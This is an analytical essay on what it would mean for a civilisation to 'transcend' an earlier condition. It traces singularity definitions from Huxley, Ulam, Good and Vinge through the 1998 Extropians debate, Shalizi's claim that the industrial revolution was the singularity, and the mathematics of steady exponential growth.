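# Transcendence as a Criterion for Technological Change

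## What it would mean to transcend an earlier condition

To transcend an earlier condition is to go beyond it. Writers on technology usually use the word when they compare two eras and find "more" or "better" too weak to describe the gap. They disagree on whether going beyond means exceeding the earlier condition by some amount or leaving it for a different kind of condition. Much of the argument over the technological singularity depends on this question. The singularity is a proposed transition, usually tied to greater-than-human intelligence, after which earlier models of human affairs would no longer apply.

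Suppose a forager from 12,000 years ago could spend a week in a present-day city. Foragers then had fire, stone tools and fully human language, but no writing, metal tools or towns. The visitor would find several million strangers living side by side, rooms lit at midnight, and meat that nobody in the building had hunted, and would hear someone speaking from another continent. Nothing in a forager's life would have suggested that people could do these things, and the visitor might reasonably decide that the city's inhabitants were no longer the same sort of people.

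People today sometimes draw that conclusion on the forager's behalf. The general inference is that a civilisation has crossed a threshold if it exceeds anything an earlier one could have imagined. A threshold here is a point or stretch of change that separates two conditions, so that one can say which side a civilisation is on. It is not obvious why the limits of people's imagination would show that history contains such a threshold. Many small steps, each unsurprising to the people who took it, can add up to something that nobody at the start could have pictured, and there may still be no threshold between the start and the end.

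### Three senses of the word

In the simplest sense, to transcend an earlier condition is to exceed it in some measurable amount. A city holds more people than a forager's camp, moves goods faster and stores more food. A claim of this sort needs a unit and a minimum increase, because otherwise any increase would count, even one camp catching two more deer than its neighbours.

In a stronger sense, transcending an earlier condition means removing a limit that defined it. Among foragers, what a dead person had known survived only in the memory of the living. Writing removed that limit when it was still only a few marks on clay, whereas a city can grow tenfold without removing any limit. It is hard to say, however, which limits defined the earlier condition. Bostrom's essay *The Future of Humanity* raises the same problem about which features of the human condition are fundamental, and accepts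 that people can reasonably disagree. It lists some that qualify by almost any standard: whether life from Earth goes extinct, whether it colonises the galaxy, and whether human biology is fundamentally transformed. Judged by those examples alone, the forager and the city dweller are still in the same condition.

The third sense is becoming something that the earlier concepts cannot describe. A forager could point at a skyscraper, but describing a mortgage requires the ideas of interest, legal title and a court that will enforce a thirty-year-old promise. The forager lacked those ideas but could presumably have learned them, since a forager's child brought up in the city would learn what a mortgage is. So "cannot describe" may mean that people lack the concepts at a given time or that they could never acquire them, and the second is a much stronger claim.

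The biologist Julian Huxley used all three senses within a few pages of *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015), where he proposed that name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole. He wrote that modern control of nature already transcends the "tentative fumblings" of our ancestors, which compares how well both eras did at the same task. He also expected people to overcome hunger, chronic disease and the stunting of their mental powers, which he regarded as standing limits on human life up to his own time. Finally, he held that once enough people could sincerely profess transhumanism, the species would reach "the threshold of a new kind of existence". He expected the gap between that existence and ours to be as wide as the gap between us and Peking man, the fossil humans found near Beijing.

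Huxley's definition of transhumanism fits poorly with the comparison to Peking man. He defined it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", by realising new possibilities of human nature. Biologists place Peking man in another species, *Homo erectus*. If the coming difference is as large as the one between Peking man and us, it is hard to see in what sense man remains man, and Huxley did not explain. Later writers on the posthuman, a being or society that has left the human condition, inherited this problem. Some test for greater capability, and others for separation from humanity.

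### From von Neumann to Vinge

In December 1957, the year of Huxley's essay, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was drafting an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. Ulam reported that this trend seemed to lead towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

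The wording is Ulam's. He does not date the conversation and reports it without quotation marks, although he quotes von Neumann directly one sentence earlier. The same words already appear in the draft preserved with the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958).

The phrase "as we know them" defines the change relative to particular observers, in this case Ulam and von Neumann, two mathematicians of the 1950s. Their sentence would come true if human affairs ended, or if they continued in a form that neither man would have recognised. A forager could have correctly said the same about the coming of farming. Just before this sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Such a change of interests could be enough to end human affairs as von Neumann knew them, even without a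 great increase in power.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, starting from an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) finds the same theme in Good's passage and Ulam's, that of accelerating technical change leading quickly to a state that would challenge the current human condition. But Ulam's standard is what people in the 1950s were used to, while Good's is the ability of the cleverest human, which does not shift with every change of custom.

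The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the two passages together in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium in 1993. He thought that von Neumann had still been considering "normal progress", whereas he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, whether it came from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", and the word "our" makes the criterion depend on the observer again. His essay thus contains two tests, whether superhuman intelligence exists and whether present-day understanding fails, and he expected a single event to meet both.

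### The 1998 debate

The economist Robin Hanson thought that discussion of the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how he tried to remedy this in 1998 by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, including Good and the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen people commented, not including Good or Minsky. Vinge answered each comment, and from 6 to 20 September the discussion was open to anyone on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for early transhumanists. A 2013 anthology reprinted eight of the comments as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), immediately after Sandberg's survey, *Models of Technological Singularity*.

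Several commentators found that one word covered several ideas. In his comment, the Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on three meanings that Anders Sandberg, another participant, had distinguished. In the "transcension", people become more than human, by augmentation or by uploading their minds, and turn into something completely different and unknowable. The "inflexion point" is where an S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and starts to level off. The "prediction horizon" is the date after which we can no longer foresee or understand much of what happens. Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas, because people who accept it tend to say that nothing can be known about the world afterwards, which ends the discussion.

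The inflexion point is the only one of Sandberg's meanings with an exact definition. In the standard equation for S-shaped growth, which Sandberg applies to knowledge, the rate of growth is

X′(t) = r(K − X)X

where X is what is known at time t, K is the most that could ever be known and r is a constant. When X is small the bracket hardly changes and growth is close to exponential, that is, by a constant percentage per unit of time. Growth is fastest at X = K/2 and slows from then on. So the curve has a perfectly definite midpoint, but nobody can locate it in advance without an estimate of K, and while X is small the data carry very little information about K. A society could pass its inflexion point without noticing. Nor would passing it make anyone incomprehensible to anyone else.

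Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, made a different cut. Bostrom's comment separates three claims that Vinge seemed to hold together:

- Verticality: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: somebody creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: there is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

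Bostrom asked what we should say if verticality and superintelligence turn out to be true but unpredictability turns out to be false. Either there was no singularity, or there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", but one worth settling so that people do not misunderstand one another. The choice also matters in practice, because anyone who writes a test for the singularity has to decide which of the claims must hold, and two people who decide differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same future.

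Bostrom wanted to remove unpredictability from the definition. He pointed out that it is a strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible, not merely limited. Nobody could then have a reason to steer towards a good outcome, since nobody could tell what any present action would lead to. Vinge replied that verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He defended a milder form of unpredictability, saying that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and harder to know. His concept therefore depends on only one of the three claims, superintelligence.

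Peter McCluskey objected to the name "singularity". In mathematics a singularity is often a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and McCluskey thought this association led people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a sudden vertical jump when an S-shaped curve was more realistic. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead. Vinge largely agreed. He said he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and had borrowed the word from physics, where it marks the point at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He liked "the transcendence", but thought its main weakness was that people sometimes connect it with religious transformation. The new name would have removed the suggestion of infinity but kept the ambiguity Bostrom had found, because "transcendence" can equally mean exceeding an amount or becoming indescribable.

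The debate had limited success in defining the concept, as Hanson admitted. On 16 September, four days before the debate ended, he told the list that he had been wrong to expect a concept specific enough to hold the discussion together. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans.

By 2009 Sandberg could list nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One was a "phase transition" to new forms of organisation, which might be a difference in kind, such as the replacement of humanity by posthumans. Another was infinite progress in a finite time, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible. He sorted most of the rest into accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion, and credited the grouping to Bostrom's 1998 comment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also taken part in the debate, had drawn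 a similar division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He added that the core claims of the three schools support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who predicts dates by extending a smooth curve cannot also maintain that the future beyond a certain date is unpredictable.

### Relative and absolute criteria

Applying any meaning of "transcend" requires a criterion, which can be relative or absolute. A relative criterion compares a society with some observer or era, as in "a hundred times what our ancestors could do". An absolute criterion uses fixed quantities or properties that do not depend on who is judging, as in "the world economy doubles in less than a century".

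Hanson's figures show how the two tests differ. *Models of Technological Singularity* reports that he fitted three growth modes, long periods of roughly steady doubling, to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The hunting and farming modes fail the absolute test and the industrial mode passes, and a forager applying that test to the same figures would have to reach the same result.

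The relative test is less stable because its result depends on which ancestors we compare ourselves with. World output is a crude proxy for what people could do. A hundredfold increase in it takes about 6.6 doublings, which is roughly 1.5 million years in the hunting mode, 6,000 years in the farming mode and 42 years in the industrial mode. If "our ancestors" means whoever came before us, an industrial society passes the test again every 42 years, which makes it hard to call the test a threshold. Naming one set of ancestors, such as the foragers of 12,000 years ago, solves this problem because there is a single date at which output first reached a hundred times theirs.

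An absolute criterion depends on someone's choice of quantities, such as a century rather than a decade or a millennium. The forager in the city was not marvelling at a doubling time, and the more firmly a test is tied to fixed quantities, the less it has to do with the astonishment that first suggested a threshold. Wording also matters, even among people who all measure machines against humans. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis lack support. He states the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving artificial agents will, within a short time, exceed the average person's intelligence by orders of magnitude. Good asked for a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person, and a machine might well do that without exceeding the average person's intelligence by orders of magnitude.

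The main positions disagree on three questions. The first is whose viewpoint to measure the later era against. From the ancestral viewpoint, meaning the knowledge, values and expectations of people at an earlier date, we may already have crossed the threshold. Mike Lorrey, who wrote on the Extropians list, instead pictured a horizon that recedes as people advance, so they never cross it. The second question is whether transcending is a matter of degree or of kind. Vinge held that only greater-than-human minds would make a difference of kind, however rich and capable ordinary humans became. The third is whether anyone can recognise the threshold beforehand or only afterwards. A test that specifies a doubling time can be written today and checked later against events, whereas a test that requires human affairs to become unrecognisable gives no result until someone who has crossed the threshold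 can look back.

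## The view that the threshold was crossed long ago

Some writers think the singularity has already happened, and the idea is older than the 1998 debate. Vinge recalled on the Extropians email list (1998) that an audience member at a 1982 artificial intelligence conference thought one version of it "had happened centuries ago". In this gentle version, people and their machines gradually grow into a single larger system.

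The best-known statement of this view is *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a short blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010). Shalizi wrote that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". He introduced this as a "semi-crank pet notion", but the argument is serious.

### Shalizi's six marks

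Shalizi lists six features that people usually expect of a future singularity and concludes that all of them were present in the nineteenth century.

He begins with technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses cannot extrapolate it far ahead. He gives no examples of such geniuses, but Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo would qualify, since all three lived through the beginnings of industry and expected growth to stop. He then lists a disorienting transformation of human life, including its ecology, mentality and social organisation. Few historians would dispute that industrialised countries went through this.

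Another mark is the "annihilation of the age-old constraints of space and time". In January 1815 British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news was still at sea. From 1866 a telegraph cable could carry such news across the Atlantic in minutes, which clearly removed a limit that had defined an earlier condition.

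The embrace of "the fusion of humanity and machines" is the weakest item. Writers on a future singularity usually mean implants or uploaded minds. A mill hand kept pace with a spinning frame all day but left it behind after work, and Shalizi gives no example of a closer connection between person and machine.

His last two marks are vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which he finds in the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, and the implacable drive of those systems to draw in more and more of the world. He apologises for the word "drive", because the systems have no purposes and "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", although they never stop calculating. They play the role in his account that a superhuman machine plays in other people's. None of the six marks requires a mind greater than a human one, so Vinge could accept them all and still deny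 that the singularity had occurred.

Shalizi also explains why science fiction writers keep putting the event in the future. He borrows Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva flies at dusk, meaning that people understand an age only as it ends.

### Firms that know more than anyone in them

Damien Sullivan had reached a similar conclusion twelve years earlier, in a post to the Extropians email list on 13 September 1998 with the subject line "Singularity: been there, done that". He started from Vinge's fiction, in which conditions in a region called the High Beyond allow more complex organisation, so civilisations there can make devices that people elsewhere may understand but cannot produce. Sullivan thought that rich countries have much the same advantage over poor ones, because mass literacy, dependable contracts, secure property and a working price system let people cooperate on projects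 that none of them could grasp alone. He thought cleverer individuals had little to do with it.

Sullivan had heard that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He noted that thirty years earlier, a huge structure of firms had "crystallized" out of the market to send people to the Moon, then dissolved when the country would no longer support it. The head of a large company has an ordinary human mind, but makes decisions that rest on far more prior work than one mind could do. Sullivan concluded that the singularity has happened, "or we're in it", as far as superhuman accomplishments and beings are concerned.

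Sullivan was willing to call such organisations superintelligences, whereas Shalizi denies that markets and bureaucracies are intelligent in any familiar sense. Whether the threshold was crossed long ago depends largely on what it means for no single mind to be able to grasp something. Nobody understands the whole of a 747, but each part has engineers who understand it and could teach it to others. Sullivan did not give an example of a product whose parts nobody could explain, which would be a much stronger case.

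He also accepted that one kind of singularity had not yet happened. He thought direct links between brains would revolutionise individual lives and might end what it now means to be human. For society as a whole, he expected the same type of process that rich societies already have, perhaps running more efficiently. He suggested that an economist watching people dissolve into a "soup of thinking abilities" might record only "a modest increase in GNP".

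### Five authors and their dates

The science fiction writer Terry Bisson put the break within the lifetime of his parents' generation. In an editorial for the magazine *Postscripts*, he wrote that he and his readers would die in the same world they were born into, but that his mother did not. She grew up in a small town in western Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city. People made the overnight steamboat trip there once a year, when they sold the tobacco crop. She had only read about the tenor Caruso in the newspaper until she heard him on a wind-up record player. In middle age she flew to New York in three hours for her son's wedding.

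Bisson thinks the curve of change began 500 years ago with printing and the European discovery of America, went straight up around 1900 and has since flattened. He says the iPod was already in the Victrola, an early record player. The flattening is the doubtful part of his argument, because it may be only a pause. He also held that computers would never tell us anything we had not told them to, which is no longer true.

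The philosopher Alva Noë dates the crossing much earlier. In *The Singularity Is Already Here*, he argues that machines have already taken over the world, because we are the machines. People have always extended their bodies with tools, from sticks and rakes to guns and phones, and they think with words, pictures and other symbols they made. He calls human beings "naturally artificial". If a singularity requires an intelligence built out of artefacts, then on his view ordinary human intelligence already meets that requirement.

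The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) endorses Shalizi's argument in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, but gives slightly different dates. He argues that before 1800 economies changed little over any century, so economic life was the background to historical events and seldom part of them.

| Author | What made the break | When |
|---|---|---|
| Noë | Tools, words and other symbols | From the dawn of human history |
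| Sullivan | Language, money, writing and law, which make large firms possible | No single date; perhaps still under way |
| DeLong | Industrialisation | 1776 to 1914 |
| Shalizi | Industry, markets and bureaucracies | The long nineteenth century, over by the end of 1918 |
| Bisson | Recorded sound, telephones, cars and aircraft | Steepest from about 1900 |

Much of the disagreement arises because Noë looks at how people think, Sullivan at how they cooperate, and Bisson at how much change one person can see. All three could be right by their own criteria, but then history would contain several singularities, and any future one would be the next in a series. Noë's date raises a further difficulty. Judging a change from the ancestral viewpoint requires someone who lived before it and had expectations, and before people had language, nobody could have said what they expected.

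Patrick Nielsen Hayden (2010) reprinted Shalizi's post on his blog in *Awaiting the owl*, and within hours commenters had proposed more dates: Gutenberg's press, the spread of literacy before Gutenberg, Sumer 5,000 years ago, the Roman Empire and the beginning of farming. One suspected that the industrial revolution seems bigger than the others only because it is "closer to us in the rearview mirror".

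### Whether the industrial revolution stands out

Luke Muehlhauser tested something close to that suspicion while he was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* charts six measures of human wellbeing and power from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, output per head, the share of people above extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. All six bend sharply upwards soon after 1800.

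Average life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years throughout the pre-industrial period, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World output per head, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then rose to $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed 9.7 per cent of the world's population, yet even that had no lasting effect on these trends. He found no other transition in recorded history close in size to the Industrial Revolution.

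The commenter was referring to the way an exponential curve always looks steepest near its latest point. This effect disappears on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant percentage is a straight line. In a companion post, Muehlhauser notes that the jump between about 1800 and 1870 is still visible on such a scale. But the choice of axes matters. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) includes a very crude plot of world output against its doubling time, in which the industrial revolution is almost exactly on trend.

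Muehlhauser describes his conclusions as speculative. His figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West, and he found no long-run data on happiness. He names the agricultural revolution as the closest rival, but it predates written records. Output per head would also understate earlier changes. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, whom DeLong quotes, attributes flat incomes before industry to population growth rather than a lack of technical progress. Farmers who learned to grow more food raised more children, so average income ended up roughly where it had been.

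The same figures make Shalizi's closing date of 1918 look early. Output per head rose between three- and fourfold from 1800 to 1900, and nearly tenfold over the next century. DeLong divides the change into a first stage, from 1750 to 1870, that opened up the possibilities, and a second, from 1870 to 2010, that set the patterns of modern life. By his dates, only the first stage was over by 1918. He adds that in 2013 only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year.

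### Slow growth in Britain

Britain industrialised first, and its own growth figures are surprisingly modest. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head rose by 87 per cent between 1760 and 1831. Their successor Nicholas Crafts cut the estimate to 29 per cent. E. A. Wrigley, a historian of population and energy, reviewed the revision in a British Academy lecture. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, cites these rates from Crafts for the growth of output per head:

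- 1700 to 1760: 0.31 per cent a year
- 1760 to 1780: 0.01 per cent
- 1780 to 1801: 0.35 per cent
- 1801 to 1831: 0.52 per cent

If output per head grew by 0.35 per cent a year, it would rise by about 15 per cent over a forty-year working life, less than many people today would expect in a decade.

Later research has revised the details but still finds no sudden leap. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, found no trend growth per person before the 1660s, followed by two accelerations, one before the industrial revolution and one after it. The Economics Observatory's *What's the historical context for Britain's low productivity growth?* puts trend growth above 0.8 per cent a year between 1660 and 1710, with a significant take-off only from about 1820 and a peak of 1.25 per cent in the mid-nineteenth century. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during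 the Industrial Revolution*, found that workers' real earnings grew more slowly than output per worker, and average real wages did not start to rise until around the 1860s.

Wrigley accepts that there was an industrial revolution but thinks economists have looked for the wrong thing. Its key feature, in his view, was less an acceleration of growth than "the absence of any deceleration". He calls earlier economies organic because they took nearly all their food, fuel and raw materials from plants and animals. An acre that grew firewood could not also grow wheat, so expansion in one industry eventually held back the others.

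By Wrigley's figures, plants on all the land of the United Kingdom could supply at most the energy of about 40 million tons of coal a year, and people could use only part of that. In 1913 British mines produced 287 million tons of coal, more than seven times that maximum. A society can remove a limit of this kind while its growth rate hardly changes, so Wrigley's account supports Shalizi better than the growth figures do.

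### What people at the time could see

Smith, Malthus and Ricardo all knew about the limit to growth, and none expected anyone to escape it. Smith noticed that the Dutch government could borrow at 2 per cent while the English government paid 3. He took this as a sign that Holland was running out of profitable investments and approaching its "full complement of riches", after which it could grow no further, and he expected England to follow. Malthus published his argument that population tends to outrun food in 1798, just as it was ceasing to apply to his own country. In 1817 Ricardo attributed the limit to the laws of nature. The Industrial Revolution was more important than the French one, but people living through it in the 1790s would have been astonished to hear so. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, concludes that the change was for the most part "curiously and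 instructively imperceptible to contemporaries".

This is good evidence for Shalizi's claim that even geniuses could not extrapolate. But Sandberg's prediction horizon covers both failing to foresee and failing to understand, and the economists only failed to foresee. They reasoned correctly from the premise that land must supply nearly all energy and materials, but coal made that premise false. Ricardo would have easily understood the correction if someone had explained it to him.

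Wrigley's claim is also somewhat too broad, because several people did notice. Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, quotes the journalist William Combe, who wrote in 1789 that Arkwright's spinning machine "portended a considerable revolution" in British manufactures. In 1812 the poet Robert Southey complained of a "tremendous change" over the previous forty years, and in 1814 the writer Patrick Colquhoun said that the progress of manufactures "exceeds all credibility". These observers were mostly looking at cotton mills and steam engines, which were spectacular but made up a small part of the economy.

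Foreign visitors were better placed than most Britons to see the overall change, because they could compare Britain with another country and not only with its own recent past. Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, examined about ninety diaries and travel accounts by foreign visitors. They found that visitors after 1815 were more aware of a new kind of society than most Britons were, including the governing elite and writers such as Austen, Keats and Wordsworth. The term "industrial revolution" seems to have caught on first among French, Belgian and German observers, with one use as early as 1799.

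A writer at The New Atlantis raised a different objection, replying to Shalizi that a singularity that can happen without our noticing, or whose happening is open to debate, "cannot be the Singularity that its worshippers hope for". This is a fair point about their hopes, since people who expect a final transformation of the world expect it to be obvious. But a threshold may still have been crossed, because the British evidence suggests that a society can escape one of its oldest limits without most of its members noticing.

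### Fitting the list to other periods

Shalizi drew up his checklist knowing what the nineteenth century contained, and he set no quantity for any of its marks, so the list is worth testing on a period he did not choose. In Sumer 5,000 years ago, people who had lived in villages built cities. Writing carried messages across distances and between generations, temple officials ran a bureaucracy, and cities took control of the surrounding countryside. On a generous reading, Sumer meets four of the six marks. It lacks only exponential technology and the fusion with machines, which was also the weakest item for the nineteenth century.

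Pace separates the two cases. DeLong's remark about centuries suggests a way to make this precise, by requiring that an economy change its basic structure within a hundred years. Sumer would probably fail that test and industrial Britain would pass. Muehlhauser's measures also help, because he did not pick them to match Shalizi's list and they still single out the period after 1800. Some hindsight remains, because he too chose them after the event, and measures per head favour industry over farming, whose main effect was to increase the number of people.

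### Adapting with the same minds

Another objection is that people adapted to industrialisation. The grandchildren of farm labourers worked in factories, used telephones and flew in aircraft, all with the brains their ancestors had. Vinge similarly described past technological changes as horizons, which the human mind is flexible enough to accommodate. If unaltered human beings could adapt, perhaps industrialisation was a large change rather than a singularity.

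But successful adaptation shows how a change looks to people who have already adapted, and very little about how it would have looked beforehand. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, asked Parliament to imagine a man who had left Britain before 1792 and was now returning for the first time. Hardy quotes Liverpool's conclusion that the man would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered". The man's neighbours had adapted during those thirty years, but that would not have made the country less strange to him. Many of those who adapted most easily had also never known anything else.

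Bisson describes how his mother held both viewpoints. Near the end of her life, her mind often wandered back to her childhood. One night he drove her along the bypass around her old town, past neon signs and traffic, with Elvis on the radio and his wife calling on the car phone. His mother sat up, looked around in delight and asked, "What happened here?" She had lived through all the changes, but she was seeing the place as she would have as a girl and did not recognise it.

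The reply is sound, but it makes the problem with the checklist worse. If a change qualifies whenever it would have astonished people who lived before it, then farming, cities and writing qualify as easily as industry does, and the industrial revolution can no longer be called *the* singularity. Shalizi needs a stricter standard than astonishment, one that excludes Sumer.

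## The view that there is never a moment of crossing

If a generation crosses a threshold when its technology would have astonished its ancestors, then many generations have crossed one, and hardly any of them noticed. People experience a large change in small pieces, each of which soon becomes ordinary. Writers have drawn two opposite conclusions from this. Some hold that the threshold moves away as people approach it, so nobody will ever cross it. Others, including the head of OpenAI, hold that people are crossing it now, but at no particular moment.

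### A horizon that moves with the observer

On 16 September 1998, a few hours after Hanson gave up on finding a precise concept in Vinge's work, Mike Lorrey sent the Extropians email list a chart he had typed in keyboard characters. Its horizontal axis is time, measured from the observer's present, and its vertical axis is advancement. The curve climbs from the lower left, runs almost level through the present and turns sharply upwards on the right, next to a vertical wall with the word "singularity" running down it. Lorrey labelled the present "human", the past "animal" and "savage", and the future "superhuman".

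Lorrey wrote that the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future. It will NEVER be reached." The chart moves with the observer. He expected the curve to contract as people advanced, which would bring the wall closer, but he thought people would also become more intelligent and see further up the curve, which would make up for the contraction. Observers at every stage would therefore find the wall still ahead of them and would go on calling themselves human.

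On this view, people never pass their own horizon but can be well past someone else's. Lorrey was sure that some people alive in 1998 found the new internet civilisation "superhumanly incomprehensible", which put its members beyond the singularity as those people saw it. He expected such gaps to widen until each country held several civilisations that could not understand one another. Damien Broderick joked in reply the next day that this must be why outsiders use such "awe-struck terms of worship" as "geek" and "nerd". The joke points to a weakness in the argument, since people who find a technology baffling or dull may still be able to learn it. Lorrey gave no example of anyone who could not.

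The artificial intelligence researcher Alexander Chislenko had made a similar proposal in his comment for the 1998 debate. He preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer, offers many points of entry and has an "ever-elusive position". He pointed out that every prediction comes from an observer who picks certain quantities and estimates them for a certain date. Published forecasts of population or oil prices might be fairly accurate, but he thought those quantities no longer reflected the progress of civilisation, and that nobody had a good model of whatever did. He concluded that most people had already reached the point of unpredictability. The future would keep looking about equally confusing to them, and only the speed of change would vary.

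Lorrey's horizon stays ahead of everyone, whereas Chislenko's varies in distance from one observer to another. Most individuals are already past theirs, but large research organisations may push theirs back by building better and better models. Chislenko also noticed that people keep changing the quantity they watch. They plotted population growth until it slowed, then energy use until that slowed too, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He thought it natural to watch whatever is about to peak and to see all of history as preparation for it. If he was right, the threshold recedes partly because people keep changing what they measure.

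Lorrey's view is different from a forecast that keeps slipping. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". Quiggin would be proved wrong if such a machine arrived next year, but no machine could prove Lorrey wrong, because anyone who saw it would still be "human" by his chart and would still see a wall ahead. Vinge accepted that people who became greater than human might see only a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change too large for unaltered minds to absorb.

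### Why steady growth has no special point

Lorrey offered a drawing and no calculation, but part of his claim follows from simple mathematics. Let q be some measure of capability, such as economic output, and suppose that it grows exponentially. Then

q(t) = q₀e^(rt)

where q₀ is the starting amount, t is time in years and r is the growth rate. To compare a generation with its ancestors of T years before, divide the later amount by the earlier one:

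q(t + T) / q(t) = q₀e^(r(t + T)) / q₀e^(rt) = e^(rT)

The date t cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the growth rate and the length of the gap. If output grows by 2 per cent a year, people always have about 7.2 times the output of people a century earlier, whether growth began two or fifty centuries ago.

Now take a test of the form "we have transcended our ancestors if we can do k times what they could", where the ancestors are the people of T years before. A society passes if e^(rT) is at least k, which means that r must be at least (ln k)/T. There is no date in that condition either, so a society that grows steadily passes the test in every generation or in none. With a gap of a century, two such tests give these results:

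| Growth per year | Output compared with a century earlier | "Twice our ancestors" | "Ten times our ancestors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.02 times | Never | Never |
| 0.5% | 1.65 times | Never | Never |
| 1% | 2.70 times | Always | Never |
| 2% | 7.24 times | Always | Never |
| 4% | 50.5 times | Always | Always |

The result can change only if the growth rate changes. Suppose that output has grown by 0.02 per cent a year for at least a century, and that the rate then jumps to 2 per cent and stays there. Over the next hundred years, the ratio of current output to output a century earlier rises from 1.02 to 7.24, where it remains. People pass the "twice" test about 34 years after the jump and a "five times" test about 81 years after it, but they never pass an "eight times" test. The growth rate changed only once, so the choice of k determines when people pass the test and whether they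 pass it at all.

Such jumps have happened before. By Muehlhauser's figures for world output per head, people would have failed a "five times" test across a century in 1900 and passed it in 2000. Hanson reminded the Extropians that rates of progress had risen greatly over the past hundred thousand years, even though human brains ran no faster. A test of this kind can therefore detect an acceleration but not identify its cause.

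Naming one fixed set of ancestors avoids the cancellation and gives a definite date. If output grows by 2 per cent a year from 1800, it reaches a hundred times its 1800 level in about 2033. But starting from 1850 moves the date to about 2083, and growth in 2033 is the same 2 per cent as in 2032.

The same formula applies to Lorrey's claim that better foresight makes up for faster change. If people can imagine a world with up to F times their own capability, they can see (ln F)/r years ahead. Someone who can imagine a 7.2-fold increase sees a century ahead when growth is 2 per cent a year, but only about 50 years ahead when it is 4 per cent. To see a century ahead at the faster rate, that person would have to imagine a 50-fold increase.

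Lorrey had reason to expect some improvement in foresight, because he thought technology would make people more intelligent, but not to expect that improvement to balance the acceleration of growth. If growth accelerates faster than foresight improves, the wall gets closer. If the percentage growth rate keeps rising with size, as in hyperbolic growth, the ratio is no longer constant and the argument does not apply.

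### Kelly's phantom and Kurzweil's event horizon

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar argument from graphs in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog The Technium. He called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential curve, the same effect that Nielsen Hayden's commenter compared to a rear-view mirror. At 2 per cent growth a year, the last 35 years take up half the height of a graph with ordinary axes and the last 116 years take up nine tenths, whatever year the graph ends.

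Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin (who had in fact died in 1790) drawing the graph in 1800 and deciding that the singularity was happening then. Kelly later added drawings by Philip Winston, who started with a curve that turns vertical in 30 years' time and extended it ten years at a time. With each extension, the old vertical part flattens until it looks level, and a new one appears at the end. Kelly concluded that the singularity is "always near, always right now, and always in the past", and therefore meaningless.

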